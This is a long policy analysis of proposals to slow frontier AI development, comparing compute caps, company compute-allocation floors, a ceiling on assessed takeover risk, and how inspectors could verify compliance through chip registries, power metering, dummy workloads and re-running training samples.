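| | Miotti and Wasil | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP, including the computation used to run the model | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Duties begin at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP |
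| Limit on hardware or speed | None | 10^20 FLOP/s for a running system | More than 16 H100s only in monitored sites |
| Exemptions | MAGIC | Discarded trial models | Uses that the technical body authorises |
| Body in charge | MAGIC | National regulators, then an international agency | Technical body under a US–China council |
| Illustrative run | Must stop after 35 hours | Can finish, at a tenth of the cap | Must stop after 35 hours |

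When MIRI proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers had already trained models with more. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its successor R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's draft agreement estimates that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Its drafters set the limit low to leave a margin for better methods, and they cite the naval treaty of 1922, which required the leading powers to scrap dozens of warships.

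Aguirre's cap, by contrast, was larger than any training run known when he wrote, but runs may outgrow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would go from runs of 10^26 FLOP to 10^27 in 17 months. Outsiders cannot say exactly how close the newest models are to the cap, because few companies publish how much compute they use for training.

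### From compute to danger

The case for a cap depends on three assumptions: that more computation makes models more capable, that more capable models are more dangerous, and that regulators can count computation reliably.

There is good evidence that more compute makes models more capable, and the link may be stronger than the scaling laws alone suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, many gains that seem to come from new methods also depended on bigger runs, and a cap would hold some of them back too. However, the finding is extrapolated from smaller experiments and covers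 only pretraining.

Capability tracks danger less closely than compute tracks capability. Aguirre calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". He notes that an AI system expert in virology could deserve extra scrutiny even if it could do little else, and it might need far less computation than a general chatbot. Ansari cites work by Puri which found that models well below existing compute thresholds can pose significant safety risks. A cap can still help prevent superintelligence if building it takes enormous computation, but it does little about small models built for a harmful purpose.

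The draft agreement gives the best reason to accept such a rough measure: limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Pachocki's perplexity limits don't solve this problem either.

Counting operations is simpler than measuring capability, but someone has to decide where a training run begins and ends. MIRI's definition of training includes large automated searches for the best training settings, whereas Aguirre doesn't count discarded trials. Two regulators could therefore apply the same cap to the same project and disagree about whether it exceeds the limit.

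### How fast better methods erode a cap

A fixed cap permits more capable models every year as algorithmic efficiency improves. If it improves by a factor g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

At threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until it fits under a 10^24 cap |
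|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.1 years |

Published estimates span this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of three to four times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives 3.5 times from METR's data on how long a task AI can complete, but it bases the effect of extra compute on only two families of models.

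MIRI's own estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is far higher, at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the least training compute used to reach each level of capability fell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made similar direct comparisons and found reductions from twofold to 400-fold a year. The median was about tenfold, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data.

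The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers pretraining up to 2023, so it misses most of the recent gains from post-training. MIRI includes those gains, but its method may overstate the efficiency of a small model trained on a larger model's answers, because the small model's total leaves out the computation used to produce the larger one. A model that reasons for longer before answering can also score well on tests without extra training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the price of a given test score, which it finds falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that fall, and better methods account for a factor closer to three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concludes that efficiency improves at least several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns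 that the estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

MIRI's higher figure measures how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that someone else has already reached, which is the relevant rate when a dangerous model already exists. At threefold a year, a developer could match gpt-oss-120B within MIRI's cap after about a year and a half, and at sixteenfold, after seven months. But if every country obeyed the cap, nobody could build larger models for others to learn from, so developers would probably catch up more slowly than the pre-cap figure suggests.

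### Computation after training

Like a perplexity limit, a limit on training computation misses what a model gains from longer reasoning. It also misses the gains from having a model produce many answers and picking the best.

MIRI's agreement would let existing models keep running, and its list of approved methods doesn't cover techniques such as prompting that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models are an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs. They still thought the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely through the use of AI, which makes it harder to assume that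 the models of late 2026 lack this ability. Scher and colleagues write that once running a model is enough to do dangerous work, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive monitoring.

Aguirre's total does include the computation used to run a model. A system that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then worked on one problem at the maximum speed he would allow, 10^20 FLOP/s, would use up the rest of its allowance in 58 days. If a person makes a significant change to the system's input, however, the earlier computation behind that input no longer counts. The rule therefore restricts systems most when they work for long periods without people, which suits its purpose. But regulators would need a record of everything that contributed to an output, and would have to decide how much human involvement was significant.

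### Copying and extending larger models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with less computation. Ansari describes a loophole, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a company trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and sells a distilled version that falls below the legal threshold. A cap would prevent this with new teachers, because training them would be illegal, but it wouldn't remove the dozens that already exist.

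Aguirre's accounting adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total, so distillation doesn't lower the count. This is easy to apply when a company uses its own model as the teacher, but much harder when the training data comes from the public internet, where models wrote some of the text and nobody has recorded which ones. MIRI could instead leave distillation off its list of approved methods. That would bar it from runs above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller runs need no approval.

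Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for pretraining. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, 1% is 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would have to approve a run of that size, but it would be within the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The limit applies to each run, so a developer might divide a large modification into several smaller ones. Inspectors who recognised the pattern could refuse the later runs if these were larger than 10^22 FLOP. Smaller runs could go unobserved, although the developer would need more than ten of them to match one run at the limit.

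Aguirre would count the compute used for fine-tuning toward the original model's total. This prevents a developer from evading the cap by splitting up the training, but it makes hardly any difference for most models. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be fine-tuned 900 times, using 1% of the original training compute each time, before it reached his cap of 10^27 FLOP.

### Training across many sites

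Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, so developers can spread a run over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Splitting a training run among many small clusters could undermine a rule based on cluster size. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s take two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the work could be divided without loss, 25 such clusters would take about a month, using hardware worth around $12.5 million, and 200 clusters, worth $100 million, could perform 10^26 operations in a year. The agreement forbids this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to find 200 small sites instead of one large one.

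Real projects would do worse than this arithmetic suggests. Dividing the work loses some efficiency, and the agreement's limit on each small cluster's memory restricts the size of the model that cluster can train. It is still unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. A developer could also disguise one run as many. Ansari cites a RAND study's calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory be presented as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's approval rule begins.

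Milton Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari quotes, says AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control over networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. His argument is strongest against a permanent cap. For now, the largest runs use huge clusters that are hard to hide, and a cap could slow them even if smaller groups evaded it.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

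All three proposals let the authorities lower the cap as methods improve. This keeps permitted capability roughly constant, but the rule reaches more people each year. If MIRI's limits fell threefold annually, the cap on training would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years. The limit on unmonitored hardware would fall from 16 H100s to five after one year, and to a single chip after two and a half. Eventually it would reach ordinary computers. Long before then, low caps would hamper university groups and small companies that pose no danger. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable.

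Annual adjustments could also come too late. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires a review at least once a year, so if algorithms became sixteen times more efficient in a year, the cap could be sixteen times too high by the time the parties met. Single discoveries are even harder to anticipate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

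MIRI therefore wants to restrict the research as well. Its draft agreement covers work that would make general AI systems much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical division would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

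The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and these would have considerable drawbacks. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. In the US, the nearest precedent is the law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it, and the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. The restrictions could also obstruct the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for, since safety and capability research are hard to separate.

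Enforcement might be feasible for mainstream AI, because relatively few people can do the work. The draft agreement estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It describes enforcement as less certain for other approaches to machine intelligence, which might need only a few researchers and commonly available computers.

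## Rules on how companies divide their computing power

A cap on training runs misses most of the computation behind a new model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models took about a tenth of it. The rest included experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. An allocation floor limits all research and development, because it reserves most of a company's compute for other uses. The company can still own as many chips as it likes and run them at full speed.

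The AI Futures Project published the most developed version in August 2026, among its proposals for US regulation. The group would introduce its four options roughly in order of difficulty, starting with a short pause, followed by either allocation floors or the nine-month rule on the age of models, and eventually a ceiling on risk.

### From a pause to fixed shares

One way to impose the pause would be to let companies use their compute only to serve outside customers, with any surplus left idle. Users would keep their chatbots and companies their revenue, but nobody could train a frontier model. The group regards this as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

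Some progress would continue during the pause, because companies could produce training data in advance to use afterwards, and engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. A strict pause would also stop any safety research that needs compute. The group would like to exempt that research, but someone would then have to distinguish it from capability research, which would complicate a pause whose main attraction is its simplicity.

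The floors would let training resume. As an example, the group suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. They could instead donate the 25% to outside safety organisations. The remaining 5% would cover all capability work, including training, experiments and any AI systems doing research. Either floor could slow development on its own if it were high enough. The group combines them so that companies keep earning money while safety research gets more resources.

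The government would adjust the floors based on how fast capabilities were rising. It could measure this with an index like Epoch AI's, ideally with some private tests that developers can't prepare for. The group doesn't specify how large a rise should trigger a change. Auditors with inside access would check how each company used its chips, though the group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

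### How companies divide their compute now

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so most of the figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It also gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, just over half of that year's total. Epoch AI derives a 2025 split for Anthropic from press reports, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates a newer one from the company's registration document.

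| Company and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 26% | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About 45% | About 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | About 40% | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At most 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | At least 66% |
| Under the example floors | Any amount | At least 70% | At least 25% on published safety research, at most 5% on capabilities |

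OpenAI moved towards the proposed floors between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic has moved away from them. To comply, Anthropic would have to double the share of its compute that serves users and cut everything else from two thirds to less than a third. Most of that remaining compute would have to go to published safety research.

Anthropic could probably find customers for the extra capacity, since it says demand for its models consistently exceeds its compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, nearly seven times what it spent on serving paying customers. It could therefore cut its prices a long way to sell the extra capacity and still cover the cost of serving. A 70% floor might raise its profits at first, but would reduce them later, when it had fewer new models to sell.

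Anthropic is unlikely to accept that loss alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not, but it wants any other pacing measures to cover the whole industry.

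Regulators would also have to decide which chips the 70% applies to. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI reckons that counting those chips or leaving them out could change its estimates by 10–25%. Suppose a developer controls 100,000 chips and a cloud partner runs its models on another 25,000. If only the developer's chips count, it must use 70,000 of them to serve customers. If the partner's chips count too, the floor rises to 87,500, but the partner already supplies 25,000 of those, so the developer has to provide only 62,500. The choice matters more for Google, which also uses its chips to recommend advertisements and serve cloud customers. If a regulator counted the whole company's chips, Google might already meet the customer floor, and it would be allowed 5% of a much larger fleet for capability research.

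### What 5% of a large fleet can do

Suppose a company has a million chips like those in the illustrative training run, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieving 40% of it. The time to reach 10^26 FLOP is:

whole fleet: 10^26 ÷ (1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

5% share: 10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

The rule makes the run 20 times as long, at 58 days, but that is still much less than the 145 days that 20,000 chips would need. A fleet of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

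The run would take 58 days only if the company used its whole allowance for it. If the company kept OpenAI's 2024 proportions and used only a tenth of its research compute for final training, the run would have 5,000 chips and take about 19 months. A company under a 5% limit would have to choose between training a large model and doing the experiments needed to learn how to train it well.

A percentage rule gets weaker as fleets grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. By those estimates, 5% of its fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 87,000 H100s, not far below the 103,000 in its entire fleet two years earlier. The table compares the 5% share with a fixed limit of 50,000 chips if the example fleet keeps growing at that rate.

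| | Fleet | 5% share | 10^26 FLOP with the 5% share | 10^26 FLOP with 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 million | 50,000 | 58 days | 58 days |
| After one year | 4 million | 200,000 | 14 days | 58 days |
| After two years | 16 million | 800,000 | 4 days | 58 days |

If a company had previously spent half its compute on capability research, the rule would cut the compute for that research tenfold. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to the old amount after ln(10) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.7 years. It would stay about 20 months behind where it would have been, but would grow as fast as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete as proportional to growth in compute, so in that model a constant share would cause one long delay but no lasting slowdown. The model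 does not allow for a runaway driven by better software alone, which is the case that most worries supporters of pacing.

An absolute limit would slow growth itself, because companies could no longer increase their research by buying chips, though they would still buy them to serve customers. Regulators would have to set the limit as an amount of computation rather than a number of chips, because newer chips are faster. Fifty thousand of the example chips perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP every 30 days. An absolute limit would also allow every company the same amount of research compute, whereas a 5% limit gives OpenAI nearly three times as much as SpaceXAI, whose fleet is smaller.

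Better algorithms would still weaken an absolute limit, as they weaken a cap on training runs. The collapse of the rule would also be more dangerous under an absolute limit than under a percentage. After two years, a company held to 5% could increase its research compute twentyfold overnight, while one held to 50,000 chips could increase it 320-fold. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as a possible mechanism but recommends percentages that the government adjusts.

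A fixed amount of compute reserved for safety research becomes a smaller share of the total as a company adds chips. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. If the compute it had secured meant the chips it was using at the end of 2023, the promised amount was equivalent to about 20,600 H100s, or 1.2% of its fleet two years later. OpenAI also set no yearly amounts, so it could put off most of the work without breaking the promise. A legal minimum would need to be a share of a company's current compute, measured over short periods.

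### Keeping research out of the customers' share

Without further rules, a developer could move research into the 70% meant for customers by buying training data that an outside firm has produced with the developer's model. The same loophole exists under an internal waiting period. If 5% of the customers' 700,000 chips in the example fleet produced such data, the developer would gain the equivalent of 35,000 chips on top of its 50,000 for capability work.

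The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to agree not to buy any AI-generated data, and not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers. The second ban has a drawback, since conversations with customers show where a model fails or behaves dangerously. Developers could still read these conversations to find faults, but could not train on them to fix those faults.

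Neither ban clearly covers help with research. Two developers could buy access to each other's models for their researchers, and each sale would count as serving an outside customer. Regulators could prevent this by counting such use as the buyer's own capability research, but the buyer's 5% would then include chips in another company's data centre.

### Why companies would have to publish their safety research

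Because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish what they do with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used it for capability research would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors could focus on checking whether the company had published everything, which is easier than determining what the research was for.

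Publication could also make the research less useful. A company would be reluctant to run safety experiments on its newest code if it had to reveal that code afterwards, so researchers might study older or simplified systems instead. The group would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, if they got approval first. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance was still made public.

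The group is unsure how well this would work, so it would start with a safety floor of around 5%, which is small enough to tolerate even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the research improved safety without advancing capabilities much, and then raise the safety floor to, say, 25%. In the meantime, a 70% customer floor would leave a quarter of all compute for capability work. Limiting capability work to 5% from the start would require a 90% customer floor.

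Publication is a weaker deterrent for a company that can exploit a result faster than its rivals, or on more chips. Any capability advance that still gets published as safety research also reaches every developer, including those the rule doesn't cover. The group thinks a competitive alternative would be to keep the research private and have auditors judge whether it is about safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the company would gain from using its capability insights, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly. This protects trade secrets, but it requires the judgement about what counts as safety research that publication was supposed to avoid.

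thezvi likes the idea of a minimum for safety but sees obvious problems in pinning down what it means. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post wants the reserved share to include research into whether AI systems have distress-like states or interests of their own. Publication would do nothing to settle that disagreement, because it shows what a company studied, and people would still differ over whether it was safety research.

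### When the delay comes

The AI Futures Project added the 70% and 25% floors to its mathematical model of AI progress. It assumed the floors would begin at "Automated Coder", the point where AI companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates of when this point will arrive range from 2027 to 2030 and change quickly. In spring 2026, the project reported that one member's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

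The model also assumes that safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share for capability work is 10%. This is equivalent to a fifth of the safety compute going to capabilities. Nobody has measured the true fraction. If it were half, the effective share would be 17.5%.

On these assumptions, the floors add a lot of time between Automated Coder and superintelligence, but, as with a weekly idle day, most of it comes while capabilities are relatively low. A rule that halved the speed of research would add a year to a year-long stage but only a month to a later, month-long one. The group would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could help more with alignment and government. Starting the floors earlier makes this worse in one respect, because it delays Automated Coder but adds less time after it. Even so, the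 whole group would begin a trial of moderate pacing now, preferably with a safety floor of 5–20%, to work out the details of publication.

IFP, the think tank for which Fist and Khan write, would tie any shift of resources to a danger threshold to avoid using up the delay early. The government would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications or working on safety. IFP's plan is harder to evaluate than the floors because it doesn't specify shares of compute, thresholds or incentives.

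### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government limit risk directly. Several independent organisations, with the same access as employees, would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates for each company and require it to stay under a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

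The 1% comes from an illustration. The group supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China, and that there are three frontier companies. If each ran an independent risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the total would be:

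1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But slower progress makes the period longer, and over 30 months the same ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60%. A monthly ceiling would therefore have to fall as development slowed, or the risk added by the extra months would cancel much of the safety that slowing down was meant to provide.

The group admits that its 1% ceiling is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group still expects companies to find the ceiling difficult to meet, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

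Unlike a compute floor, a risk ceiling gives a company a reason to choose safer methods. A company limited to 5% of its compute wants the most capable model it can get from that share. Under a risk ceiling, it might choose a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient, and it could move faster when it had good evidence of safety. thezvi finds this option the most interesting of the four, although it is harder to implement.

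A risk ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement, because nobody can measure the probability of a takeover the way an auditor can count chips. METR's existing report on frontier risks, produced with the companies' cooperation, contains no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. A compute floor applies to every company equally, and a breach is easier to prove, so governments have good reason to keep one as a backstop even after adopting a risk ceiling.

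Both systems also need auditors whose access companies cannot revoke. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post points out that METR's access to Anthropic, the only example so far of employee-level access, is voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings caused it little trouble, then restrict access when an audit might delay its training.

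## How inspectors could check compliance

Even if a company cannot revoke an inspector's access, the inspector needs evidence that the company cannot easily fake. The inspector has to find the chips, check whether they are running and work out what they are computing, and each task is harder than the one before. Some engineers would rather build the limit into the hardware to make the rule harder to break.

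*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the available methods on the assumption that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. It concludes that most methods need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. A company answering to its own government would be easier to check. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms from deployable now to speculative, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

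### Finding the chips

An inspector would start with sales records, because few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen such factories worldwide as of 2023. A chip registry would extend those records to cover each chip's whole life. The manufacturer would give every chip a unique identifier, and owners would report when they sold, moved or destroyed a chip.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry with identity checks on buyers. The registry would be part of the paper's "Compute Pause Button", a plan for temporarily halting all training runs above a set amount of computation.

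A registry records where chips should be, and even a small error rate matters. If it correctly tracked 99% of five million chips, it would lose track of 50,000, more than twice as many as the illustrative training run uses. It would also miss chips sold before it began, unless someone counted them. Customs data can show suspicious trade routes, but only after the chips have moved. A registry reveals how much capacity each company owns, which is commercially sensitive, but it doesn't reveal code or training data. Ansari considers a registry a near-term option that needs engineering work but no new science.

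Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because several modest sites can now work together as one large one. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, then install cameras to check that none left. This could begin immediately if the owners let them in. This method wouldn't find undeclared chips, including those abroad.

Location checks could reduce the number of visits inspectors need to make. A trusted server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Replies to several servers narrow down where the chip could be, while revealing only its rough position.

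The weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could answer from another location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. Hardware that could protect the key from a government still needs research.

### Seeing whether the chips are running

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a busy site has to draw power and carry the heat away. An inspector can compare the electricity meters with the flow and temperature of the cooling water, and a mismatch would suggest that someone had tampered with one of them. The meters need to be on the supply to the servers, since a site with its own generators can run its chips while drawing little power from the grid. Infrared cameras can detect the heat of a large site from outside, which also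 helps inspectors find undeclared sites.

Power readings are useful mainly for rules that stop all work. They can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation of similar size, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Low traffic on the site's outside connection suggests that the site isn't serving customers, but it doesn't rule out training, which requires little outside traffic once the data is on site.

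Data centres already meter their power, and inspectors could start visiting them now. Inspectors could tell from the meter readings when a company was training and how much spare capacity it had, but not what it was building. Visits show only what is happening on the day, and Ansari notes that they take too much labour to be used for continuous monitoring. Surprise visits make cheating between inspections riskier.

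### Inspecting a 20,000-chip site

Suppose the owner of the illustrative 20,000-chip cluster declares it idle for a month. The servers would draw about 25 megawatts at full load, based on the estimate by Sastry and colleagues for H100 chips. Their draw at rest depends on the equipment and its settings, but suppose it is a fifth of the full load.

| State of the site | Power to the servers | Power per chip |
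|---|---|---|
| Full load | 25 megawatts | 1.25 kilowatts |
| Switched on without work | 5 megawatts | 0.25 kilowatts |
| Switched off | Almost none | None |

A site at full load is impossible to miss, because it draws five times as much as it should. The difficulty is partial use. Fans, storage and maintenance make the resting load vary, so suppose the inspector accepts readings up to 10% above 5 megawatts. Each chip that starts work adds one kilowatt:

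chips that could work unnoticed = 500 kilowatts ÷ 1 kilowatt = 500

At the speed assumed throughout, 500 chips perform 2 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need almost 16 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the meter is good enough to rule out a frontier training run. But the same chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft agreement, in 58 days. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures that Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a third of the margin.

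The hidden total could be somewhat higher, because chips usually do more computation per unit of energy when they run below full speed. The inspector also needs frequent readings, because if she saw only the month's total consumption, the owner could use the same margin to run all 20,000 chips for 18 hours. A meter that reported every minute would show the load jump from 5 to 25 megawatts.

Switching the servers off makes the check much more precise. The inspector could seal the circuit breakers and expect a power reading close to zero. With a margin of 50 kilowatts, only 40 chips could run unnoticed, and they would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Rules on idle periods should therefore require owners to cut the power to their servers, even though restarting them takes longer.

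### Filling idle chips with dummy work

If an owner is unwilling to cut the power or let inspectors into the building, the owner could instead prove that the chips are busy with useless work. The AI Futures Project mentions this method, called proof-of-work. The inspector sends each chip a stream of unpredictable problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. If the chip has to work at full speed to answer in time, it has no capacity left for training.

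The deadline needs some slack, because chips of the same model vary in speed and messages take time to arrive. If the inspector accepts answers at 95% of full speed, the site can keep the equivalent of 1,000 chips free for other work, twice as many as the power meter would miss. A faster way of solving the problems would free still more. The inspector must also know that the answers came from these chips and not others elsewhere, so dummy work still depends on the registry and secure keys.

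Keeping the 20,000 chips busy for 30 days would use 14,400 megawatt-hours more than leaving them idle, and the extra electricity would cost about $1 million at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. In a cheaper variant, the inspector fills each chip's memory with random data and asks for small pieces of it at unpredictable times. This leaves no room in memory for a model. If the deadlines for returning the data were too loose, though, the owner could defeat the test by keeping the data on another device.

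Both variants expose almost nothing, because the inspector supplies all the data. They are still only proposals for AI data centres.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Most of the rules in earlier sections let the chips keep working, so the inspector needs to know what they do. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of every job. The inspector verifies as many jobs as possible, then asks whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

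At 40% of its peak speed, a chip in the example cluster performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The site's 20,000 chips provide about 175 million chip-hours a year (20,000 × 8,760).

| Forbidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's year | Share the inspector must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 40% | More than 60% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.4% | More than 99.6% |

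A high cap is much easier to verify than a low one. Verification is also harder for larger developers, because they could combine unexplained hours from several sites. For a company with a million chips, an inspector would have to account for 99.99% of the chips' time over a year to rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, mainly to bill their customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the companies would also add up each customer's hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. They wouldn't need to see the customer's code. A customer could stay below the threshold by dividing a run among several providers, unless the providers shared their totals. A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep the records, so an inspector has to test whether the company's own records are accurate.

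### Re-running samples of declared work

An inspector can check a training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters, records which data it used next, and gives the inspector a hash of each saved copy, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The inspector later picks a few stretches of the run at random, starts from the saved parameters, and checks whether training on the same data produces the next saved copy. Because chips round numbers slightly differently, the inspector has to accept a close match.

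The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − false share)^samples

Suppose the developer divides the 145-day run into 10,000 stretches of about 21 minutes. If the developer invented 10% of them to hide other work, an inspector who samples 30 has a 96% chance of finding at least one false stretch. If only 1% are false, the inspector needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance. Yet 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, enough for a run that MIRI's cap would forbid. Repeating 300 stretches takes 3% of the original computation, which would take a separate cluster of 1,000 chips 87 days.

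The inspector also handles the developer's most valuable secrets, including its code, training data and model parameters. Ansari reports Shavit's suggestion that the two sides do the re-running on a neutral cluster they both trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, but they take far too much computation at this scale. Ansari rates re-running as a method that still needs research.

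### Tapping the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to a separate recorder. Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange large volumes of data, while a chatbot's answers are small, so even encrypted traffic gives some indication of what the chips are doing. A company could disguise the pattern by sending extra traffic or spacing out its exchanges.

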